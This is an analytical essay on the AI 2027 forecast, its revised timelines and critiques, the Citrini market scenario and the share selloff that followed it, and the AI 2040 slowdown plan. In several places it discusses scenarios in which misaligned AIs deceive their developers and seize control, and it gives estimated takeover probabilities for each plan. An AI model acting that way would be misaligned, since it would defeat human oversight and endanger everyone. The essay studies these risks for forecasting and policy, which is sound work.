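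The authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, which is different from choosing the most likely event at every step. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance each month. In the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one is about 63%, but a writer who always picked the most likely outcome would include none. Lifland thinks the story probably has too few strange events. The authors also had to give their AIs a specific goal, though Lifland recalls putting the chance of that goal at only 10% or 20%.

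AI 2027 came with five supporting forecasts, but the story's date began as Kokotajlo's judgement. The forecasts for computing power and the AIs' goals largely came before the story. The models of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve after that, came later and mainly explained the authors' reasoning. The authors made few changes to the story because moving it to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

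The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They tried to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but could not find one whose geopolitics seemed realistic. Lifland considers this a useful finding. It doesn't show that no such path exists, but a government counting on a long pause should know that people who wanted to describe one could not write a version they believed.

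### The year in the title

The AI 2027 team did not think superhuman AI would probably arrive by 2027. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), published at the launch, that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely single year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning only about one future in five would move faster.

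The most likely year and the median year differ when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance reaches 50% only at the end of 2029, and AGI has a 75% chance of not arriving by the end of 2027.

Many readers missed the distinction. When *My AI Predictions for 2027* argued for later dates, one of the AI 2027 authors answered that "we actually all agree on that". In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his date for the end of humanity. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), they had compared the old most likely year with a new median, and some had attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo. The newspapers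 were right that his forecast had moved later, as his median had shifted by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. The group admits that it had not displayed its old medians prominently. It added a clarification to the foreword in November 2025, seven months after the story began circulating with 2027 in its title.

### Grading the predictions for 2025

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measurable prediction a pace multiplier, which is how fast a quantity actually changed divided by how fast it changed in the story. A multiplier of 0.5 means the quantity changed half as fast as predicted. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

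Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company's in the story. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

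The overall figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors combined the predictions within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. For example, if the seven computing predictions ran at full pace and the other eight, spread across four categories, ran at half pace, the average of all 15 would be 73%, but the average of the five categories would be 60%. The authors preferred the grouped figure because they were less sure what AI could do with a given amount of computing power than how much computing power there would be. That is a sensible reason, and they published both results.

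The choice affects the forecast because the authors use the multiplier to shift the story's dates. In the story, the takeoff fills 2027, starting about 21 months after publication and ending after about 33. At 65% of the pace, those periods become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would run from about May 2027 to July 2028. The authors also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved their own estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

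Stretching the calendar in this way assumes that the story has the right events in the right order. The 2025 results cannot test that assumption, because the takeoff comes later. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, like earlier technologies, would also have predicted better coding agents in 2025. The most relevant early measure is how much AI speeds up AI research, which advanced at only 17% of the predicted pace. Lifland says this is mostly because the authors later decided they had overestimated the speed-up at the starting point, so its growth since then was closer to their prediction than the 17% suggests.

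Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. As in the story, companies advertised agents that could book a trip or order food, but few people used them, while coding agents were already changing programmers' work. The authors marked some of these predictions as easy. For example, the story's account of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. They were wrong to give OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, and put the real gap between the top American companies at no more than two months.

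Someone who works on AI adoption in Hamburg and has no connection with the authors tracks 53 of the story's predictions. About a year after publication, the tracker listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as too early to test. That puts 27, or 51%, at least on track. The share rises to 61% if the predictions too early to test are left out, and to 87% if the emerging ones are left out too. None of these percentages accounts for how surprising each prediction was. The tracker is more useful for showing that the story's dangers tended to arrive early and its advances in capability late.

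The forecasting company FutureSearch, the most cautious contributor to the original timeline forecast, noticed the same thing. In the story, a model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares this with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said had become able to find thousands of unknown security flaws through general improvements. Anthropic restricted the model to about 40 organisations, much as OpenBrain keeps a dangerous model to itself in the story. Other parallels are looser, such as FutureSearch's comparison between the story's officials sidelining people who sympathise with AI safety and the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist the whole of Anthropic. FutureSearch admits that it cannot count how many details came true. It moved its median for superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032 to 2031, and that is probably a better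 measure of what a sceptic had learned than the list of resemblances.

### Dates that moved both ways

In 2018, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about 2070. By the end of 2022, it was 2027. The table shows his later forecasts and defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
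| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In 2025 the authors moved their dates later as they corrected their model and saw somewhat slower progress than they had expected. In early 2026 they moved the dates earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the length of software tasks AI could complete seemed to be doubling about every four months, not every 5.5 months as they had assumed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed them.

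The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point a company would rather have AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave AGI, as the table defines it, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

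Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report by METR, the organisation that measures task lengths, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone was multiplying the pace of improvement by about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues reckoned that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

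Both inputs are uncertain. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard the test questions were assumed to be. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would range from 1.08, almost nothing, to about 2.5. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence.

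Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. Either the model or the measurement was wrong, or something unlikely happened, and the group mainly looked for faults in the model. When the group adjusted the full model to match METR's estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Several simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. This rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, but several of the methods use data from Anthropic, so an error in that data could affect them all.

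### Planning around a moving date

Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that AI companies had about a 50% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Six weeks later, the group thought this would probably happen in 2027. He was right to change his mind in response to new evidence, but a senator who had written the 2028 date into a bill would already have been relying on an old forecast.

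Long lead times make this worse. Suppose a government needs three years to protect its data centres against the theft of AI models, and wants to finish by Kokotajlo's median date for AGI. In January 2026 it could have planned to begin in December 2027. By November 2026 the group's estimates centred on roughly the end of 2027, so the government would have needed to begin in late 2024. It could instead have decided to start as soon as there was at least a 10% chance that AGI would arrive before the work was finished. Early in 2026 Lifland thought that Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. On that estimate the government would have started in January 2026, and the November update would not have changed its start date.

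Measures that help only if the early date is right are harder to justify. A health service that stopped training doctors because it expected AI to replace them soon would do great damage if AGI took another 15 years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He rejects plans that assume there is more time than that, and also plans that would fail, with no fallback, if the crucial events came later.

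An adaptive plan would tie its actions to a signpost, such as the speed-up of AI research, rather than to a date. *AI 2027* is useful here because it says which quantities should change first. But the speed-up is hard to track. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation and internal data to estimate it, and a government without similar access would learn that the speed-up had passed a trigger point only when a company chose to disclose it.

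### The timeline model and its critics

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the code behind the forecast of superhuman coders. One of its main curves, to which the forecasters gave about 40% of the weight, assumed that each doubling of the length of task AI can do would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time T, then infinitely many doublings take:

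T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = T ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If T is 4.5 months, as the authors estimate, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the AI's initial ability. Someone tested this by changing that ability from 15-minute tasks to 15-nanosecond ones. In the full model, the most likely arrival date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one predicted infinitely long tasks and the other tasks of a few months. In the authors' second model, the forecasters had described fitting a curve to scores on a research test, but the code used dates that they had chosen by judgement. And a graph that Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared as the story's prediction did not come from either model.

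Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and conceded several points, including the mistake in the graph. That mistake later affected the grading, because METR's measurements showed coding ability improving at 66% of the pace of the curve on the graph but at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the actual model. They did not concede the main issue, arguing that a forecast has to include important influences even when nobody has good data on them, and that theirs was the least bad model available. A corrected version gave median arrival dates of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, but still gave a 25% to 40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027.

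*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that much of the dispute is over how closely a model must match past data, and that titotal sometimes asks too much. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another blogger calls the critique "phenomenal" but defends the use of imperfect models. The blogger had already set the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero when trying out the code.

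I think titotal has the better case on the model itself. A calculation that gives nearly the same answer for inputs of minutes and nanoseconds adds little to the forecasters' intuition, though the graphs made it seem to add more. Lifland moved his own median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model that followed from the criticism. If AI does automate research in 2027, the forecasters will deserve credit for their intuition but not for their 2025 equations.

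### An attacker without defenders

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, leaves the dates aside and objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay the same. The story has medicine curing cancer and even ageing by 2029, and he argues that a world with that technology could also defend itself against a bioweapon in 2030. He estimates that better air filtering could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, instant testing threefold, and a modest boost to immunity by another 1.5 times. Together these would cut the spread 18-fold, about enough to stop measles, in which each case can infect up to 18 others. He adds that software developers could use AI to find their own bugs before attackers did, and that personal AIs could help people resist manipulation.

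Buterin himself says these defences work only if the dominant AI does not already control local security everywhere, cannot hack all the defences at once, and cannot persuade people that they need none. In the race ending, the AI has come close to breaking all three conditions by 2030 because governments have handed it so much power. Lifland's account on AXRP implies a similar answer, since the bioweapon was only one possible mechanism and the authors think the outcome is "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything. The AIs in the story also wait until they can survive without people.

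That reply supports the story's claim that humans lose control better than its claim that they are killed. Lifland puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, since keeping them alive would take few of its resources. Buterin's objection applies most strongly to the years before 2030, when several companies and countries might still have AIs of similar strength. The story gives OpenBrain a clear lead, but when the authors graded their forecast, they found the real companies almost level. If the companies stay that close, defence deserves more attention than the story gives it.

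### Whether the story encourages a race

Buterin also worries about the idea that safety requires one well-meaning company or country to win. The good ending of *AI 2027* depends on the United States being a few months ahead of China, which gives it time to slow down. A reader in Washington could reasonably conclude that a bigger lead would be safer, and try to get one by going faster. Gary Marcus similarly complained that such stories encourage hawks on both sides.

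The forecasters reply that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and they deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the ending they consider more likely, racing kills almost everyone, so the story gives little encouragement to race. In their November update, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Still, readers can draw their own lessons from a story, as players did when they disagreed in RAND's Two Moonshots games. No public evidence shows that a government or company sped up because of *AI 2027*, and the competition between AI companies began years before it.

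### Readers and decisions

Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website, and the authors had given talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. Lifland had expected much less attention, but he was disappointed that other people wrote so few good alternative scenarios in response. Vice President JD Vance said he had read AI 2027, which is still the best-known sign of interest at the top of government.

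Kokotajlo's testimony in September 2026 shows that senators wanted to hear from him. The scenario probably helped, but so did his past at OpenAI, which he left partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He could also point to a recent attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a "swarm" of about a thousand AI agents.

Real events also seem to explain most of the alarm in Congress that month. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) traces it to warnings from Anthropic insiders. Senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill, and *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of their motivation. It is only a guess, but some of them may have been prepared to take such warnings seriously by *AI 2027*,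 in which an employee quits and leaks evidence. The warnings had not yet produced a law. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

There is even less evidence that the scenario influenced companies. A talk at OpenAI shows that some of its staff were curious, but no company has publicly attributed a change in its research, security or spending to the scenario.

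The clearest reports of changed decisions come from individuals. Lifland says that *AI 2027* is leading people to enter AI safety work, and with a clearer picture of the danger than they would otherwise have. titotal has also seen people base life decisions on it, and considers this a reason to object to the models. Both may be describing some of the same people. Whether those people chose well depends partly on whether their new careers would still make sense if AGI arrived in 2035.

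The authors' plans changed too. After they struggled to write a believable ending with a long slowdown, their next large project became *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments act as the authors hope they will.

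## The Citrini scenario and the fall in software shares

No company has said that *AI 2027* changed what it did, but some investors seem to have acted on another AI scenario within a day of its publication. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small firm that writes about markets and the economy, posted "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on Substack. On Monday, shares in software, payment and delivery companies fell sharply, and several news outlets linked the fall to the post.

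James van Geelen, a former paramedic, founded Citrini Research in 2023 and became the top finance writer on Substack. According to Fortune (2026), he had recently claimed that his investments had gained more than 200% since May 2023. His co-author, Alap Shah, came up with the idea for the post. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* describes Shah as an AI entrepreneur and investor.

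Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is written as a memo dated 30 June 2028, in which the firm looks back on two years of crisis. It includes invented news headlines about real companies. The preface describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction", and the ending says that some of it certainly won't happen. It gives no probabilities.

### From coding agents to mortgages

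The story starts from a real event, the rapid improvement of AI coding agents in late 2025. Companies that pay $500,000 a year for software begin to ask whether they could build it themselves. Those that don't build it can still use the threat to win large discounts. Software companies respond by cutting staff and buying AI. Many of them charge per user, so they also lose revenue when their customers cut staff. A client that lays off 15% of its workforce cancels 15% of its licences.

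In most recessions, companies invest less when sales fall. Citrini Research argues that the loop in its scenario has "no natural brake" because AI replaces wages instead of adding to costs. In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total spending on the two has fallen from $105 million to $90 million, so it can keep buying AI while sales fall.

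By 2027 AI agents also do much of people's shopping. They compare every delivery service and avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments. Professionals who have lost their jobs take worse ones. A product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. Such people's spending matters a great deal to the economy, because the top 10% of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending. Citrini Research estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3–4%.

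The losses then spread to lenders. Investment firms had borrowed to buy software companies, assuming that subscribers would keep renewing. Much of the money came from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. In September 2027 the customer service software company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. Some big lenders also own life insurers and have put policyholders' savings into such loans. When regulators tighten the rules, the insurers therefore have to raise capital or sell at bad prices. Markets crash that November. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 index of large American companies has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak, and even borrowers with excellent credit are struggling to pay their mortgages.

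### What happened on 23 February

The S&P 500 fell 1% that Monday, the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7% and the Nasdaq 1.1%, according to Choe's (2026) Associated Press report, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*. A fund that tracks software companies lost 4.7%. *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, a Bloomberg report by Vlastelica and Ford, listed nine companies from the scenario that fell at least 4%, including DoorDash, Visa and Blackstone. IBM, which the scenario doesn't mention, fell 13% in its worst day since 2000.

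The table shows some of the closing figures from *AI-disruption fears send major averages lower* (2026), by the market service Briefing.com, along with other news that analysts connected to each fall.

| Company | Fall | Named in the scenario | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | No | Anthropic said its AI could modernise COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers |
| Datadog (software) | 11.3% | No | None specific |
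| CrowdStrike (security) | 9.8% | No | Anthropic had released a tool that finds security flaws |
| KKR (investment) | 8.9% | Yes | The lender Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals |
| Capital One (cards) | 8.8% | Yes | None specific |
| American Express (cards) | 7.2% | Yes | None specific |
| C.H. Robinson (freight) | 6.8% | No | None specific |

There was other bad news too. On Saturday President Trump had raised a new global tariff from 10% to 15%, and on Monday he threatened more. Choe put the tariffs first and, like Briefing.com, did not mention Citrini Research. Nassim Taleb, author of *The Black Swan*, also warned that software companies might go bankrupt.

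The selloff had begun weeks earlier. Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path*, described an early stage of it on 5 February. A week later the S&P 500 lost 1.6% in a day on similar fears, according to Fortune's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026). That was a larger fall than the one after the post. Choe's figures also show that much of the year's losses at two software companies came before the post. CrowdStrike was already down about 17% for the year on Friday and ended Monday down 25.3%. AppLovin, which makes advertising software, was down about 38% on Friday and 43.5% on Monday.

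But many traders had seen the post. Kawa, in *Software stocks crater as independent research piece details potential AI dystopian scenario*, reported that it had 4.5 million views on X. By 11 a.m., van Geelen's profile was one of the two most viewed on the Bloomberg Terminal, which professional traders use. The S&P 500 had opened roughly level and risen briefly. The broker's strategist Sosnick (2026) wrote in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* that by lunchtime the "proximate cause" of the fall was "said to be" the Citrini report. That timing fits a story that spread during the morning better than a tariff announced on Saturday, but the COBOL news also came out on Monday.

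The card companies are the best evidence that the post moved prices. They had no comparable bad news, and Briefing.com attributed their losses to fears that AI could reduce spending by people with high incomes. That is one of the main steps in the scenario, though Briefing.com didn't name the post as the source. This evidence is limited, because C.H. Robinson fell almost as much as American Express without appearing in the story. The post probably explains much of the fall in payment and delivery shares, a smaller part of the fall in software and very little of IBM's. Rennison (2026), in *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*, more cautiously calls it one factor in a modest decline. On Tuesday the S&P 500 rose 0.8%, but IBM recovered only 3%.

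### The economists' answer

That Tuesday, the trading firm Citadel Securities published *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which began with the labour market. Job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year before, and surveys showed no surge in the share of Americans using AI at work every day. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the easiest uses run out, and an AI that can improve itself does not change how long a bank takes to reorganise its staff.

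The firm's second argument is that the price of computing power would act as the missing brake. Replacing office workers would take far more computing power, and rising demand would push up its price until some people became cheaper than the machines. In Citrini Research's own example, the company saves $15 million a year by spending $20 million on AI and $70 million on staff. That saving would vanish if the AI bill rose by 75%, to $35 million. Higher prices would therefore slow replacement, but only if they rose faster than new models cut the cost of each task.

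Citadel Securities also accuses the scenario of breaking the rules of national accounting, in which:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

If output rises while consumption falls, another component of GDP has to rise. This is a fair objection to the phrase "Ghost GDP", which Citrini Research uses for output that never circulates through the economy, because somebody receives the income from that output and will spend, invest or save it. But this accounting doesn't rule out a recession, and in Citrini's scenario GDP is shrinking by early 2027. Consumption is about 70% of American GDP, so a 5% fall in consumption would take away 3.5% of GDP. AI investment, which Citadel Securities puts at 2% of GDP, would have to nearly triple to fill that gap by itself.

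Citadel Securities concludes that AI would cause a lasting slump only if it replaced nearly all labour and governments did nothing. Much less than that would be enough to produce the 10.2% unemployment in Citrini Research's scenario. Bad loans pushed US unemployment to 10% in October 2009. The crash in the scenario similarly depends on lenders whose loans all relied on the same people's salaries, a link that Citadel Securities barely discusses.

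Other critics relied more on history. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor who had not read the post "deeply", said that AI was a tool and would not replace people. Citadel Securities noted that John Maynard Keynes had expected a 15-hour week by now, but that people chose to consume more instead. Citrini Research had anticipated this argument, writing that past inventions created jobs that only humans could do, whereas AI keeps improving at the tasks that displaced workers would move to.

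*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a further reply based on "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when Britain's output per person rose while wages stagnated. Productivity can therefore rise for decades without raising wages. But Britain's economy kept growing through the pause, so the example supports the scenario's account of wages and not its account of a crash.

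### The chain in December 2026

In the scenario, the economy still looks excellent in late 2026, and the recession starts the following year. Good headline figures so far cannot refute the scenario, because both sides would have predicted them. On 25 November 2026 the American government raised its estimate of third-quarter growth to an annual rate of 4.3%, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The revision reflected business investment driven by AI, as well as consumer spending.

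Data on jobs and pay are more informative. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, found about 700,000 fewer white-collar jobs than in April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million. That fits the scenario's prediction about who would suffer. But the decline began more than two years before the coding agents improved, and it came from companies not hiring, whereas the scenario describes waves of layoffs. Workers' share of national income has also fallen. The *International Business Times* reported in December that pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

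Productivity data count against the scenario. Citrini Research imagined output per hour growing in 2026 at rates not seen since the 1950s, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that it was only 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. If companies were replacing staff with AI on the scale Citrini described, they should be producing much more per hour of work.

The brake from scarce computing power also seems to exist. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, the April sequel from Citadel Securities, Flight (2026) argues that investors had underestimated how much computing power AI would need, and that its scarcity would limit job losses. But computing power is scarce partly because companies are buying so much of it, as Citrini Research expected.

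*The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) calls the selloff a "misguided panic" and says that Salesforce, Booking and IBM are thriving with AI. A month later, however, *The SaaS debt trap* (Messer, 2026) described a second bubble in how established software companies had responded to the collapse in their valuations. Both could be right, because companies can do well for a year and still be unable to repay loans arranged on more optimistic assumptions.

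In June, the Japanese bank MUFG saw too little evidence to call private credit a systemic risk to banks, but thought it might become an issue for insurers. In the scenario, the crisis spreads through insurers. MUFG's view suggests that van Geelen and Shah picked a plausible weak point, though it does not show that a crisis is coming. The scenario's first big defaults come in the third quarter of 2027, when new claims for unemployment benefit also reach 487,000, so the most important links in its chain of events are still untested.

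### A vivid story or a neglected risk

Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist at Jonestrading, told Bloomberg that "a literal work of fiction" had caused the market to fall sharply. In this view, investors mistook a vivid story for news. The post contained few facts that professionals could not have known on Friday, and experiments had long shown that describing a chain of causes leading to an outcome can make it seem more likely than it is.

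The other reading is that the story made investors price a risk they had neglected. They already knew that AI threatened software companies. Flight (2026), in *Infl-AI-tion Risks*, had written on 17 February that fears of AI displacement were driving markets. But the links to card fees and high earners' spending may have been new to many. A DoorDash shareholder could also take the threat to the company seriously without believing in a mortgage crisis. In Asianet Newsable's *DoorDash Moat Under Threat* (2026), Shah argues that AI apps could deal directly with restaurants for about 7% of an order, compared with DoorDash's 25% ($2.80 instead of $10 on a $40 order).

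The size of the index's fall could reflect a sensible reaction. In Citrini Research's scenario, the S&P 500 peaks near 8,000, so a 38% fall would take it to about 4,960, or 28% below its level on the Friday before the post. If investors expected no loss otherwise, a 1% fall would mean they had raised the chance of that outcome by under four percentage points. The fall in American Express shares is harder to explain. If the scenario would destroy 60% of the company's value, a fall of 6% beyond the market's would mean investors had raised the chance by 10 points over a weekend. That is a large increase in response to a post whose authors said they weren't predicting anything, though the company could lose much of its fee income without a general crisis.

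*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) argues that AI shares are expensive partly because people buy them as insurance against losing out to AI, which is a reason to doubt that investors had neglected the danger. But the argument rests on a theoretical model, and investors could have bought that insurance without considering what would happen to card companies. If the post had made them want more of this insurance, chipmakers' shares should have risen on Monday, but Briefing.com reported that they made no material gains.

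Whether share prices return to their earlier level once the excitement passes is an imperfect test of whether a story contained new information, because a price change can last even when the story contained none. In May 1998 *The New York Times* ran a front-page article on a possible cancer treatment, and shares in the biotechnology company EntreMed jumped from about $12 to $52 in one trading day. They stayed above $30 for weeks, even though, as the economists Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev later pointed out, the journal *Nature* and several newspapers had reported the same findings five months earlier.

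Option prices, profit forecasts and comparisons between companies would be better evidence than the selling alone of how investors judged the scenario. If they had started to take a crash in 2027 or 2028 seriously, options that pay out in such a crash should have become more expensive and stayed so. A passing fright would mainly have raised the price of options covering the next few weeks. Analysts who had learned something about card fees should have cut their profit forecasts for those years. Researchers could also compare card companies that the post named with equally exposed ones that it didn't. Investors acting on the threat to card fees would have sold both.

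An experiment could test more directly whether the argument's content or its storytelling was responsible for the fall in shares. Researchers would give some fund managers the memo from 2028 and others a plain list of the same mechanisms and figures, then ask both groups to value American Express. Similar values would point to the content, while a markdown by only the memo's readers would point to the storytelling.

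Whichever reading is correct, the post was probably more useful for checking a portfolio's risks than as a reason to sell on Monday morning. Van Geelen and Shah suggested that investors check how much of their portfolios depended on assumptions that might not last the decade. A pension fund might own shares in a card company, lend to software firms and hold bonds from a life insurer, and consider itself well diversified. The scenario shows how all three investments could lose money together if high earners lost their jobs. The fund could add up that exposure and decide whether it could bear the loss, without guessing whether unemployment would reach 10.2% by June 2028.

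## AI 2040, a scenario used to test a plan

In the stress test that the AI Futures Project calls scenario scrutiny, an author writes a story in which a proposed policy succeeds, whereas Citrini Research wrote one in which things go wrong. If the author can't make that story plausible, the policy probably has a flaw. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published the result of a year spent testing its own proposal this way, a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040.

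### What writing the story can expose

The author adds the policy to the world as it is, then asks at each step what happens next and whether every actor is following its incentives. Other people then challenge the story with questions such as "What if the head of the leading AI company secretly wanted to be a dictator?"

Asking what happens next reveals which proposals are little more than slogans. Someone writing a story about "democratic, multinational development" of AI has to decide which countries vote, and on what. Asking also shows which strategies include no plan for after their goal is met. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the writer Gwern asks what the United States would do with the year or so before China caught up. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China the technology or just enjoy the economic growth, and each choice leads to a very different world.

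Asking about incentives reveals agreements that depend on goodwill, since countries that were racing before they signed a treaty will look for ways around it. One reader objected that governments don't reliably follow their interests, citing President Trump's tariffs. The AI Futures Project allows for this, but wants authors to give a reason when somebody in the story passes up an opportunity.

A story can also show that a policy misses the main problem. The group's example is a law that makes AI developers liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, the leading company must choose between using an AI that may be working against it and stopping while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of lawsuits hardly affects that choice. Supporters of liability can answer that they worry more about criminals misusing AI, and the group accepts this. It suggests that they write a story in which liability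 matters, then ask how much they had to change their usual view of the future to write it.

### The deal and its rivals

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) begins in a world where companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the next year the new president proposes a slowdown to China. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race.

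Neither country trusts the other, so they begin with things they can check. Chipmakers and owners of large data centres declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Within a year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Meanwhile, nobody trains new models, though people can still use existing ones.

Training resumes in 2030 under a rule that AI 2040 calls total research transparency. Companies must publish almost all their research, including how they train each model, while customers' conversations with AI stay private. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the countries stop making it more capable and spend several years learning to make it reliably do what people intend. In 2040 they give a good deal of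 power to AIs they have come to trust, and cautiously resume the move to superintelligence.

The authors compare this "Plan A" with four alternatives. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports estimates from a supplement by Eli Lifland. The estimates assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen. C+ is a variant of Plan C.

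| Plan | What the United States does | Length of takeoff | AI does not seize control | Great future | Chance of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and uses the extra time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
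| C | Relies on the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at almost full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The fourth alternative, Plan S, halts the development of more capable AI for at least a few years. The authors think it might be better than Plan A, but they expect the halt to collapse within a decade or so. By then, safety researchers would have learned less than under Plan A, because they would have had only older AIs to study and to help them.

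Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, only in the conclusion that Plan A beats B, C and D. In an August interview with Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo discussed raising his estimate of the chance that Plan A happens from 15% to 18%, and cutting Plan D's from 30% to 20%, after AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face.

### What the detail changed

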